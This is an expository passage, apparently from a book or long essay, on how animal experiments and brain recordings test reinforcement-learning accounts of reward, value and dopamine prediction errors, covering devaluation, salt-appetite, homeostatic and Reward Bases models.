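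Experimenters can also vary how a substance reaches the stomach. If a signal appears when the animal licks the substance but not when a tube delivers it directly to the stomach, the signal depends on the mouth. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* reports recordings from a group of brainstem neurons that help to limit eating. The neurons responded strongly when mice licked sucralose but did not respond when it went directly into the stomach. In taste-blind mice, the response to drinking glucose was less than a fifth of its normal size. These neurons are not a reward signal, but the same method would work for one.

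An experimenter using drops of sucrose would need to show that a drop strengthens a response more than an equal drop of water does, and that it also strengthens a different response. The experimenter would also need to measure how much of the effect remains when a sweetener replaces the sugar or when the sugar bypasses the mouth through a tube, and to record when the animal last ate and whether it had tasted sucrose before. Few studies that use food to train an animal do all of this, and most don't need to, because they are about memory or decisions and any reliable reinforcer will serve. The omissions matter when a researcher fits a learning model to the animal's choices and counts each drop as a reward of 1. If the second hundred drops do less for the animal than the first, or if half the effect arrives ten minutes late, the discrepancy will distort the model's estimate of the animal's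 learning rate or discount factor.

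## Experiments that change an animal's need after training

A drop of sucrose that gives a hungry rat a large reward may give a full rat almost none. The rat learned its values while hungry, so they don't necessarily change with the reward. Experimenters can find out how an animal represents its values by changing its need after training and watching what it does before it can learn anything new.

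The experimenter trains an animal to work for an outcome such as food, makes the outcome more or less attractive, and then tests the animal without delivering the outcome. If food arrived during the test, a rat that was already full might press the lever, eat a pellet it did not want and learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Animals that get no food eventually stop pressing anyway, so the experimenter keeps the test short and compares groups that differ only in how much they want the food.

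### Stored and recomputed values

Suppose a rat has learned the three-section corridor perfectly and then eats until another pellet would give it a reward of 0. At the entrance, the stored value of section A is still 0.81, because that value came from past prediction errors and eating does not change it. If the rat relied only on temporal-difference learning, it would set off down the corridor as usual.

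A rat with a model of the corridor could recalculate the value of section A. A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to a pellet that is now worth 0, so the value of A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the rat would have no reason to set off even once.

Computer scientists call learning from stored values model-free and the method that looks ahead model-based. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a popular theory in which both run in parallel and correspond to psychology's older distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. Burton and Balleine define a goal-directed action as one controlled by the animal's knowledge of what the action causes and by the value of that consequence. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers because reinforcement has connected the two, as in Thorndike's law of effect. The correspondence is loose, since a pure habit needs only that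 connection and no value. But neither a habit nor a stored value records which outcome the action produces.

### Making an outcome less wanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic outcome devaluation experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellets, and others an aversion to the free ones, by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate those pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no pellets, those with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than the others. Since both groups had been ill, the difference must have come from the rats' knowledge of which food the lever produced.

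Adams reported a year later that long training can remove this effect. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less if the food had since made them ill. After 500, rats with this aversion pressed as much as rats without it. The usual interpretation is that pressing began as a goal-directed action and became a habit.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it. Burton and Balleine note that changes in drive affect habits directly, so a full rat may press less only because it is less active in general. Control animals therefore eat their fill of a different food. If both groups are equally full and only the animals that ate the food earned by pressing press less, general inactivity cannot be the reason.

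### Rats that have to taste the food again

In 1992 Balleine found that a full rat does not immediately stop working for food, as a simple view of goal-directed control predicts it will. He trained rats to press a lever for food at one level of hunger and tested them at another, with no food in the test. Before the test, some of the rats had eaten the food at the new level of hunger, away from the lever, and others had not.

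| Trained | Tested | Ate the food in the new state first | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | No | Stayed high |
| Hungry | Full | Yes | Fell |
| Full | Hungry | No | Stayed low |
| Full | Hungry | Yes | Rose |

The rats had to eat the food in their new state to learn how good it was in that state, which is called incentive learning. Burton and Balleine list similar results for water, warmth, sex and changes of state caused by drugs.

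In a related experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not favour the lever. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* reports that another group, which had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before any training with the lever, did favour the lever when thirsty. So the tasting can come before the animal learns how to get the outcome.

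An animal that has been made ill by a food may keep working for it until it tastes the food again. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, quote Dickinson and Balleine on rats that had acquired an aversion to sugar water but had not tasted it since. The rats "behaved as though they were ignorant of their aversion" and kept pressing for it. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily after he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. In the usual devaluation procedure, an animal eats the food and falls ill several times, so it has already tasted the food again before the test.

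Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, repeated Balleine's experiment with mice. Pressing a left lever several times gave the mice access to a right lever, which delivered sucrose solution when pressed once. During training, the mice went without food for only two hours a day. Eleven of them then went without food for 16 hours, while a smaller group stayed at two hours. Both groups received free sucrose about once every two minutes for an hour. The next day, they could press the left lever for five minutes but received no sucrose. The hungrier mice pressed faster than they had in training, and the others pressed at about their old rate, although the difference between the groups was only borderline statistically significant.

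In a control experiment, Baltz and colleagues trained new mice after two hours without food and tested all of them after 16 hours. Only mice that had drunk sucrose while hungrier increased their pressing. Time in the training chamber without sucrose did not increase pressing, and drinking sucrose outside the chamber increased it about as much as drinking it inside.

Baltz and colleagues also trained mice after 16 hours without food, then reduced this to two hours for seven of them. After drinking sucrose in this less hungry state, those seven pressed less than before. Every mouse drank sucrose before the test, however, so the evidence that animals need to taste a food again before they work less for it comes from the rats, not from this experiment.

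Temporal-difference learning cannot easily explain why free sucrose changes how often a mouse presses the levers. The mouse did not press during the free deliveries, so no prediction error could have corrected the value of pressing. To use what it had tasted, the mouse must have known that the levers produced sucrose. But it cannot have already known what sucrose was currently worth to it, or hunger alone would have changed how often it pressed. The mouse seems to combine a model of what its actions lead to with a remembered estimate of how good the outcome is.

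The same idea applied to the corridor gives a third kind of rat. After a large meal, it looks ahead to the pellet, remembers that pellets are worth 1 and calculates 0.81 for section A, the same value as a rat with only stored values has. If it then eats one pellet in its home cage and finds it worthless, its next calculation for A gives 0, while the other rat's stored value stays at 0.81. An animal that keeps working at the old rate may therefore be acting from habit, or it may be pursuing a goal whose value it hasn't updated. An experimenter can tell these apart only by letting the animal taste the outcome before the test.

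Baltz and colleagues suppressed activity in the orbital frontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while the mice drank the free sucrose. The mice still licked more when hungrier and less when fuller, so their immediate response to the sucrose was normal. Their pressing the next day did not show the same change. The mice apparently experienced the new reward without updating their estimate of the outcome.

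### The salt experiments

An animal can sometimes respond correctly to a new need without tasting anything. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) gave rats two cues, each a metal lever that came out of the wall. Pressing the levers did nothing. One lever came out before a squirt of sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and the other before a squirt of water salty enough to disgust the rat. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds while a sound played, and the salt water arrived as the lever withdrew. The rats soon learned to keep away from the salt lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

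The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily state of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. When the salt lever next appeared, with no salt water after it, they went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

A stored value cannot explain this. Every pairing of the lever with salt had been unpleasant, so the lever's value was negative. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the rats would keep avoiding the lever until they tasted salt in the new state and found it good. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also reports that the taste changes from bad to good, but Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before they had a chance to discover this.

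Earlier experiments had found the same thing with flavours. Researchers gave rats salt mixed with a sour or bitter liquid, so that the flavour became a cue for salt. When the rats were later short of sodium for the first time, they eagerly drank the liquid without the salt, though rats normally do not prefer it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a version with tones, in which one tone came before salt water about three times as salty as the sea, another came before sugar, and a third came before nothing. The experimenters recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region involved in motivation. At first, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. After drugs had depleted the rats' sodium overnight, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The responses to the other two tones did not rise, which makes general excitement an unlikely explanation.

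### Actions and cues

The rats in Balleine's experiment behaved as if they didn't know that food is worth less on a full stomach, while the rats in the salt experiment behaved as if they knew that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. Burton and Balleine attribute this difference to what the experiments tested. Balleine's experiment tested an action, pressing a lever to obtain food, while the salt experiment tested responses to a cue, a lever that only signaled that salt was coming.

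On their account, a cue is directly connected to the brain systems that track bodily needs, so its attraction changes as soon as the need does. An animal's knowledge of what its actions produce has no such connection. It depends on the animal's emotional response when it last consumed the outcome, so after the need changes, this knowledge stays out of date until the animal consumes the outcome again.

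Both patterns can occur in the same animal within a few seconds. Balleine's rats had to press the lever for food and then push open a flap to reach it. Rats trained hungry and tested full, with no chance to taste the food in between, pressed often but did not go through the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went through the flap often.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out that opening a flap is an action too, and proposes that delay explains the results better. In this view, a bodily need immediately affects what an animal expects in the next moment but not what it expects several steps later. The salt water came the instant the cue ended, whereas a rat that pressed Balleine's lever still had to walk to the food, open the flap and start eating. The essay cites a 1995 follow-up in which tasting the food again had only a slight effect on actions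 close to the food and a larger one on actions further away. But the flap was right beside the food and may have smelled of it, so a rat that opened it could have been responding to a cue.

Experimenters could test whether the kind of behaviour or the delay matters by presenting a salt cue a minute before the salt, with other events in between. Rats with their first salt deficiency should approach this cue at once if the kind of behaviour matters, and keep avoiding it if the delay does. A lever that squirted an outcome directly into the mouth would test whether, even when an action has an immediate outcome, animals must taste that outcome in their new state of need before the action changes.

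Experiments with salt also complicate the division between actions and cues. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats that had pressed a lever for salt water while thirsty pressed it more when they were later short of sodium for the first time. The action seems to have changed even though the rats had not tasted the salt water while short of sodium. One explanation is that the chamber had become a cue for salt. Burton and Balleine cite evidence that stimuli associated with a salty solution during thirst can increase activity during a later sodium deficiency.

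### "Wanting" and "liking"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses the terms "wanting" and "liking" for two responses to reward that usually go together. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving something. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the attraction that makes an animal approach a reward or a cue for it. Berridge uses quotation marks because neither term has quite its everyday meaning. A person who wants a holiday has a goal in mind and expects to enjoy it, but a cue can trigger "wanting" without that expectation.

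*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to two earlier sources. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the animal's present state. Researchers already knew that food is more pleasant to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one. Toates suggested that need changes the attraction of cues in a similar way.

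Neither "liking" nor "wanting" translates exactly into reinforcement learning. "Liking" is pleasure when the reward arrives, and it need not be the signal that drives learning. "Wanting" occurs at the cue, where an animal would also have a learned value. Zhang and colleagues argue that "wanting" differs from this learned value because it can rise or fall while the animal's prediction stays the same. They think this happens in addiction, when a person feels strongly drawn to a drug without expecting or getting much pleasure from it.

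Their evidence includes an experiment on rats that had earlier pressed a lever for sugar. When the rats heard a cue for sugar, they pressed the lever in a burst, and amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, another region involved in motivation, made the burst larger. The extra pressing stopped when the cue ended, after about 30 seconds. The drug did not increase pressing when there was no cue or when the cue was irrelevant. If amphetamine had simply raised the rats' estimate of how good sugar was, we would expect them to press more the whole time.

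### Rescaling reward when a cue returns

Zhang and colleagues built a model of "wanting" in which a number κ, the Greek letter kappa, represents the animal's present state. They leave the stored values alone and let κ change the reward that a cue brings to mind:

$$\tilde V(S_t) = \tilde r(R_{t+1},\kappa) + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde V$ is the strength of "wanting", and $\tilde r$ is the reward adjusted for the animal's state. For most changes in state, such as from hungry to full, the model multiplies the reward by κ. κ is above 1 when the need is stronger than it was in training and below 1 when it is weaker. When κ is 1, the equation gives the ordinary learned value.

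For cases like salt, the model adds the logarithm of κ to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by κ. If κ is 5, its natural logarithm is about 1.6, so a reward of −1 becomes +0.6, and a slightly milder solution stays slightly better. Multiplying by 5 would make the reward −5, because a positive multiplier cannot turn a bad outcome into a good one. A negative κ would reverse the sign but also the ranking, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the best.

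The equation adjusts only the next reward. In the corridor, a full rat with κ at 0.1 would have a "wanting" of 0.1 in section C, where the pellet comes next. Its "wanting" would still be 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A, because the equation uses the old stored value of the section ahead. The rat would walk most of the way and then lose interest, much as Balleine's full rats pressed the lever but left the flap alone. Zhang and colleagues compare their model to looking one step ahead.

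They tested this feature with two cues in a row before a delivery of sugar. The first cue is the earliest signal of the sugar, but the second comes just before it, so a larger κ should increase "wanting" mainly at the second. After rats received amphetamine, neurons in the ventral pallidum shifted their strongest response towards the second cue. The shift appeared the first time the rats encountered the cue while drugged, before they could have learned anything new about the sugar.

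The model's main weakness is that it fits the salt result only after someone has chosen the additive version, and it does not predict when a need will reverse a reward and when it will only rescale it. It also does not explain how a salt deficiency changes the value of cues for salt without changing the value of other cues. A stored value of −1 does not show whether the unpleasant event was salt or an electric shock, so the animal must remember separately what each cue predicts. Zhang and colleagues list this among the problems for future models. They also acknowledge that the salt experiment did not separate "wanting" from "liking", because a salt deficiency increases both.

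### Reward as the repair of a deficit

The κ model needs someone to supply the effect of each bodily state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's requirements. Homeostasis is the regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar around a preferred level, the setpoint. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the distance from the setpoint determines a drive *D*, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

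$$r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

$H_t$ is the level before the outcome, and $K_t$ is the amount the outcome adds. The reward from the same outcome depends on $H_t$. Suppose the setpoint is 10, the drive is the squared distance from it, and a pellet adds 1. At a level of 4, a pellet reduces the drive from 36 to 25, so the reward is 11. At 9 the reward is 1, and at 10 it is −1 because the pellet takes the animal past the setpoint.

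Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. We can see why by rearranging the return. If $D_t$ is the drive at step *t* and never grows without limit, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal cannot change $D_0$, its drive at the start, so it can increase the return only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the rewards would cancel like the bonuses in the shaping theorem, and an animal that repaired its deficit quickly would get the same total reward as one that stayed hungry for weeks first.

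An animal tastes salt long before the sodium reaches its blood. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023) therefore gave simulated rats an estimate of how much sodium a taste will bring. The estimate starts above zero, as if inherited, and experience corrects it. They adjusted the model until simulated rats short of sodium avoided potassium chloride as strongly as real ones do. The simulated rats then drank lithium chloride as readily as ordinary salt. Real rats do too, probably because lithium tastes like sodium.

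The simulations also produced new predictions. Rats should begin to drink less before they have fully made up the deficit. If lithium chloride is the only drink available, rats short of sodium should eventually stop drinking it, because the estimate for the taste falls to about zero when no sodium follows. That would show that rats can unlearn even their inherited response to the taste of salt.

The theory explains why the reward from salt changes with need, but it does not by itself explain why a rat's response to a cue for salt changes before the rat tastes salt again. Duriez and colleagues say that their framework accounts for incentive salience because the animal's state continually adjusts the value of its actions. In the equations they simulated, though, the value of an action changes only when the agent takes the action and receives its outcome. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and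 colleagues (2024) make this criticism of homeostatic models in general. An agent with a single stored value for the salt cue would keep avoiding the cue until it tasted salt again. For the same reason, eating food away from the lever could not change the value of pressing, though it did for Balleine's rats.

Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, propose how the value of an outcome could change with need without relearning. They define motivation *m* as the desired level of a resource minus the present level and show that, for small amounts, the usefulness of an outcome is roughly *m* times the amount received. An animal can then store the amount it expects and multiply it by its present need when it chooses. When the animal has more salt than it needs, *m* is negative, so a cue for salt is repellent. As soon as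 it has less than it needs, *m* becomes positive and the cue becomes attractive.

### A separate value for each need

Reward Bases applies this idea to several needs at once. Millidge and colleagues split reward into types, such as food, water and salt, and let the agent learn a separate value function for each type by ordinary temporal-difference learning. Each type has its own prediction error. To decide what to do, the agent weights each value by its present need and adds them up:

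$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the discounted amount of type *i* that the agent expects from state *s*, and $m_i$ is its present need for that type. If the needs never changed, the total would equal the value an ordinary learner acquires. In a simplified salt experiment, suppose the need for sugar stays at 1, while the need for salt is −1 in normal rats and 2 in salt-deficient rats.

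| Cue | Sugar expected | Salt expected | Value in normal state | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt lever | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Between the last two columns, the rat changes only the weight on what it already knows, so the salt lever becomes attractive immediately, without new learning. In their simulation of Robinson and Berridge's experiment, Millidge and colleagues found that Reward Bases reproduced the sudden approach, while an ordinary temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the lever. This explanation works only if rats keep a record of salt before they have ever needed it. Millidge and colleagues think this is plausible because salt is important for survival.

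Another method, the successor representation, gives similar flexibility by storing how often the agent can expect to visit each state. The agent can then combine these expectations with any new set of rewards. But this method stores a number for every pair of states, or 1,296 numbers for a room of 36 squares. With three types of reward, Reward Bases needs only 108 for the same room, and in simulations it did about as well when the valuable object kept changing.

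The model achieves this saving by fixing the types of reward in advance, which limits what it can explain. Adams and Dickinson's rats stopped working for one kind of pellet after it had made them ill, although they were as hungry as rats with an aversion to the other kind. A single weight for food would have affected both groups equally. The model could give each kind of pellet its own type, but an animal is unlikely to have a separate type ready for every food it might eat.

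Millidge and colleagues also consider a version in which need affects learning, because animals seem to learn less about things they do not currently need. A rat with exactly the right amount of sodium would then learn nothing about a cue for salt. This version can still explain the salt result if normal rats have slightly too much sodium. The size of each correction depends on the square of the need, so a need of −1 produces as much learning as a need of 1.

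The three main results of these experiments put different demands on each model:

| | Lever press after a change in need | Lever press after tasting the outcome elsewhere | Cue for salt in a first deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What animals did | No change | Changed | Changed at once |
| One stored value, including homeostatic versions | No change | No change | No change |
| Looking ahead, with a remembered estimate of the outcome | No change | Changes | No change |
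| Looking ahead, with present need | Changes | Changes | Changes at once |
| κ model | Not covered | Not covered | Changes at once |
| Reward Bases | Changes | Changes | Changes at once |

Reward Bases predicts more flexible lever pressing than the rats showed. If a rat could reweight the value of pressing by its present hunger, it would not need to taste the food again before changing how much it pressed. No single row of the table matches the animals' behavior, but a combination does. In this combination, animals choose actions using a remembered estimate of the outcome's value, while their present needs directly adjust their responses to cues. Zhang and colleagues expect a similar combination, with "wanting", habits and goal-directed expectations operating in parallel. Because the combination was assembled to fit these results, the experiments on delay would be a fairer test of it.

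Reward Bases also weakens the usual inference from devaluation experiments. In the corridor, a rat that stored the expected amount of food for each section could multiply 0.81 by a need of 0 and stay where it was. Without knowing which section came next, it would behave like a rat that looked ahead through B and C to an unwanted pellet.

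## Brain recordings of reward, value and prediction error

An experimenter who sees only lever presses has to infer what reward and value are inside the animal. Recording from neurons gives a more direct view, and stimulating them can reinforce behaviour without food.

### Reward without food

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a brief electric current. When the electrode was in certain places, notably the septal area deep in the forebrain, the rats pressed repeatedly, and they soon stopped when the experimenters turned the current off. The current had no taste and met no bodily need. Rats also learned mazes for brain stimulation, so the stimulation passes Meehl's test of strengthening more than one kind of response.

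The result supports Sutton and Barto's view that an animal's reward is an internal signal and that food is only one way to trigger it. It later became the model for wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

Olds and Milner's experiment did not identify the signal, because an electric current excites every cell and fibre near the electrode. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) cites self-stimulation as early evidence that dopamine neurons are involved in reward. But Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the rewarding effect of brain stimulation does not have to pass through these neurons.

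Researchers can now make dopamine neurons sensitive to light and use light to stimulate only those neurons. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, mice received this stimulation whenever they performed an action the experimenters had chosen, and they began to perform it more often. When the experimenters switched the stimulation to a different action, the mice performed the new action more often and the old one fell back to its original rate. Stimulation at the same average rate but at random times did not maintain the new action, so the learning depended on the timing of the stimulation as well as its amount.

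Stimulation does not by itself show whether the neurons carry reward or prediction error. Suppose it adds an amount *b* to the prediction error:

$$\delta_t + b = (R_{t+1} + b) + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The right-hand side is the error that an ordinary learner would have if its reward were larger by *b*, so the two possibilities lead to the same learning. If *b* were 1, there were no other reward and the learning rate were 0.5, the value of pressing would rise to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three presses and level off at 1. If the stimulation instead set the error to 1 whatever the animal expected, the value would rise to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and keep growing.

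### The three dopamine responses

The case that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors rests on recordings from monkeys. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked these recordings to temporal-difference learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). When a monkey received a drop of juice without warning, its dopamine neurons fired a brief burst. After a cue had preceded the juice many times, they fired the burst at the cue instead of at the juice. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing dropped at the time the juice usually came.

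Each response corresponds to a term in the prediction error. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1 and arrives one step after the cue, and γ is 0.9. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as 0.

| Event | Reward | Plus discounted value of next state | Minus value of present state | Prediction error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
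| Cue, after training | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Burst |
| Juice after the cue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice withheld after the cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Pause |

A burst cannot simply be reward, because the cue causes a burst without delivering juice, and expected juice is rewarding but causes no burst. It cannot be value either, because the value of the situation stays high during the wait for the juice, while the burst ends within a fraction of a second. Alikaya and colleagues also describe how the burst moves to an earlier cue when that cue reliably predicts the original one. The original cue then no longer causes a burst, even though it still predicts juice.

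Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reports that about 75–80% of midbrain dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food or drink. The response begins within a tenth of a second and lasts less than two tenths. A burst can triple a neuron's firing rate. The rate can fall less than it can rise, since the neurons normally fire only three to five times a second, but a longer pause can signal a larger shortfall in reward.

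The value term includes rewards beyond the next one. In a task with several steps, the neurons' responses matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the monkey's earlier prediction of that sum. Schultz calls this the most complete match with temporal-difference learning reported up to then.

### Worth to the animal

Alikaya and colleagues describe an experiment by William Stauffer and colleagues which showed that dopamine neurons compute their errors from the utility of juice rather than its amount, so experimenters can't treat millilitres as units of reward. Utility is an economist's term for how much something is worth to the one choosing. To measure it, the researchers offered monkeys a choice between a safe amount of juice and a gamble, and found the safe amount that each monkey treated as equal to the gamble. The monkeys liked to gamble for small amounts and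 avoided gambling for large ones, which implies that an extra drop was worth most in the middle of the range. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected juice in amounts from 0.1 to 1.2 millilitres. The responses of 17 dopamine neurons closely followed the utility curve derived from the monkeys' choices.

Delay also reduces a reward's value, even when the amount stays the same. Schultz reviews choice experiments in which monkeys valued juice delivered after 4, 8 and 16 seconds about 25%, 50% and 75% less than juice delivered after 2 seconds. Longer delays weakened dopamine responses to the cues that predicted juice. They strengthened responses to the juice itself, perhaps because the monkeys had expected less or were unsure when it would come.

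These figures do not fit a constant discount factor. If the first two extra seconds reduce worth by 25%, a constant factor would reduce it by 58% at 8 seconds and 87% at 16. Reinforcement learning defines value using a constant factor, so the cue responses follow that value only approximately.

The responses of dopamine neurons also depend on perception. When monkeys had to report whether a faint stimulus was present, these neurons responded to it only when the monkeys reported detecting it.

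A burst of firing in response to an unexpected drop of juice could reflect both reward and value, even though there is no prediction to subtract. Tasting the juice puts the monkey in a new state, in which water and sugar are about to reach its gut, and the prediction error includes the value of that state. The recording shows only the total, so it does not separate reward from value. The feeding experiments had the same problem with sweetness.

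Defining worth by an animal's choices also risks the kind of circularity that Postman saw in the law of effect. If worth is whatever explains the choices, we learn little by saying that the animal chose what was worth more. Stauffer's experiment largely avoids this problem because it used choices between gambles to predict the response to juice that arrived without any choice, although it still measured worth on a scale derived from behaviour.

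Only the later part of a dopamine neuron's response to a cue distinguishes well between good and bad, so an experimenter who counts every impulse after the cue would mix it with the earlier part. Between 35% and 65% of dopamine neurons responded to cues for something unpleasant when these alternated with cues for reward, although fewer than 15% responded to the unpleasant event itself. Schultz attributes this to the fast first part of the response, which occurs before the brain has identified the stimulus. When experimenters changed the reward cue from a picture to a sound but kept the picture that signalled the unpleasant event, the proportion of neurons that responded to that picture fell from 65% to below 15%.

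### Recording, stimulation and lesion

A recording shows what neural activity correlates with, and good experimental design can rule out many explanations of the correlation. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews an example from a study of blocking. Monkeys learned that cue A predicted juice. Then A appeared together with a new cue, X, followed by the same juice. Two other new cues, B and Y, also appeared together and were followed by juice. The monkeys learned about Y but not X, because A already predicted the juice. When the experimenters later showed X and Y separately, dopamine neurons responded strongly to Y but not to X. The two cues were equally noticeable and had preceded the same amount of juice, so neither noticeability nor the amount of juice could explain the difference.

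A recording cannot show that the rest of the brain uses the signal. Experimenters can test whether it does by stimulating or silencing the neurons at the moment when an error would occur. Nasser and colleagues describe one test of each kind in rats. Stimulating dopamine neurons when food arrived after cues A and X made rats learn about X, which they would otherwise have ignored. In the silencing test, cues A and B each predicted one pellet, and the rats received two pellets when the cues appeared together, as they should have expected, so there was no error to learn from. But when the experimenters briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, the rats later responded less to both cues, as if they had received too little.

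One worry is that artificial stimulation may be much stronger than natural activity. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman reports that stimulation at the time of reward could reinforce reward-seeking even when its strength matched that of natural activity.

Dopamine may affect behaviour immediately as well as through learning, which makes its role in learning harder to isolate. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed recordings from mice that licked a spout in anticipation of water. The odour they examined predicted water equally well throughout. Even on the last day of training, mice licked more on trials when the odour produced a larger dopamine response, with an average correlation of 0.33 across 14 mice. Noise in the mouse's sense of smell could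 produce this correlation by affecting both dopamine and licking, so the researchers also examined spontaneous peaks in dopamine activity between trials, when there was no odour. Licking usually increased in the quarter-second after a peak, though not in every condition. In another experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons during a cue that never led to reward did not make mice lick. Dopamine may therefore amplify a response to an expected reward, much as amphetamine did in the experiments on "wanting". To show that stimulation has caused learning, experimenters need to test the animal later with the stimulation off, as they did with the rats that learned about X.

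Parkinson and colleagues reported in 2002 that depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens impaired both learning to approach a cue for food and continuing to approach it after learning. Because the loss was permanent, the study could show that this behaviour depended on dopamine, but not when the dopamine mattered or what it had signalled. More selective methods narrow this down. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) conclude from their work on rats, in the words of their title, that *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*. Measuring only whether the rats collected their food would have missed the effect on seeking it.

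### Errors about more than reward

The evidence that dopamine signals an error is stronger than the evidence that the error is always about reward. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) found that new but neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, and that the response faded as the cues became familiar. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022), a cue came after the reward instead of before it. Animals normally learn about such a cue, but they did not when the experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal. On this view, reward is one of several things an animal predicts, and the standard formula covers only the special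 case of reward.

### Looking back from reward to cause

In temporal-difference learning, an animal that meets a cue predicts what will follow. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) suggests that animals instead wait until something important happens and then search their memory for what came before it. In their model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks an event as important enough to explain.

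An animal that knows how often a cue came before reward can still work out how likely reward is to follow the cue, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue}) = P(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})\,\frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar arrives ten times, always after a tone. Since every reward follows a tone and rewards are a tenth as common as tones, the chance that a given tone leads to sugar is 10%.

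The two theories predict much the same bursts and pauses in the classic experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table shows six of the tests.

| Test | Prediction of standard temporal-difference models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar water arrives at random, every 12 seconds on average | Response to each drop falls slightly | Response rose |
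| Wait between tone and sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | No significant change |
| Sugar stops coming | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | Response outlasted licking |
| The tone sounds again during the wait for sugar | Pause at the extra tone | Small burst |
| Two cues come in a row before sugar | Response to the later cue develops first | Both developed together |
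| Dopamine neurons are silent from the second cue until the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

Some of these results count more strongly against prediction errors than others. Responses to two cues that develop together are a problem for one-step learning, as in the corridor, but not for a learner that uses full returns. The rising response to random sugar is harder to explain with prediction errors, because a reward should not become more surprising with experience. Jeong and colleagues argue that the mice did not need to learn what sugar was worth, since they licked eagerly from the first drop. Eager licking shows that the taste was attractive, but it could still have gained value as the mice learned how sugar benefited them after they swallowed it.

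Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on what the animal treats as a state, which nobody can observe directly. With enough freedom to choose the states, a theorist could make the model fit almost anything. The study's results count against temporal-difference models that use the conventional choices of state.

### Free water and cued water

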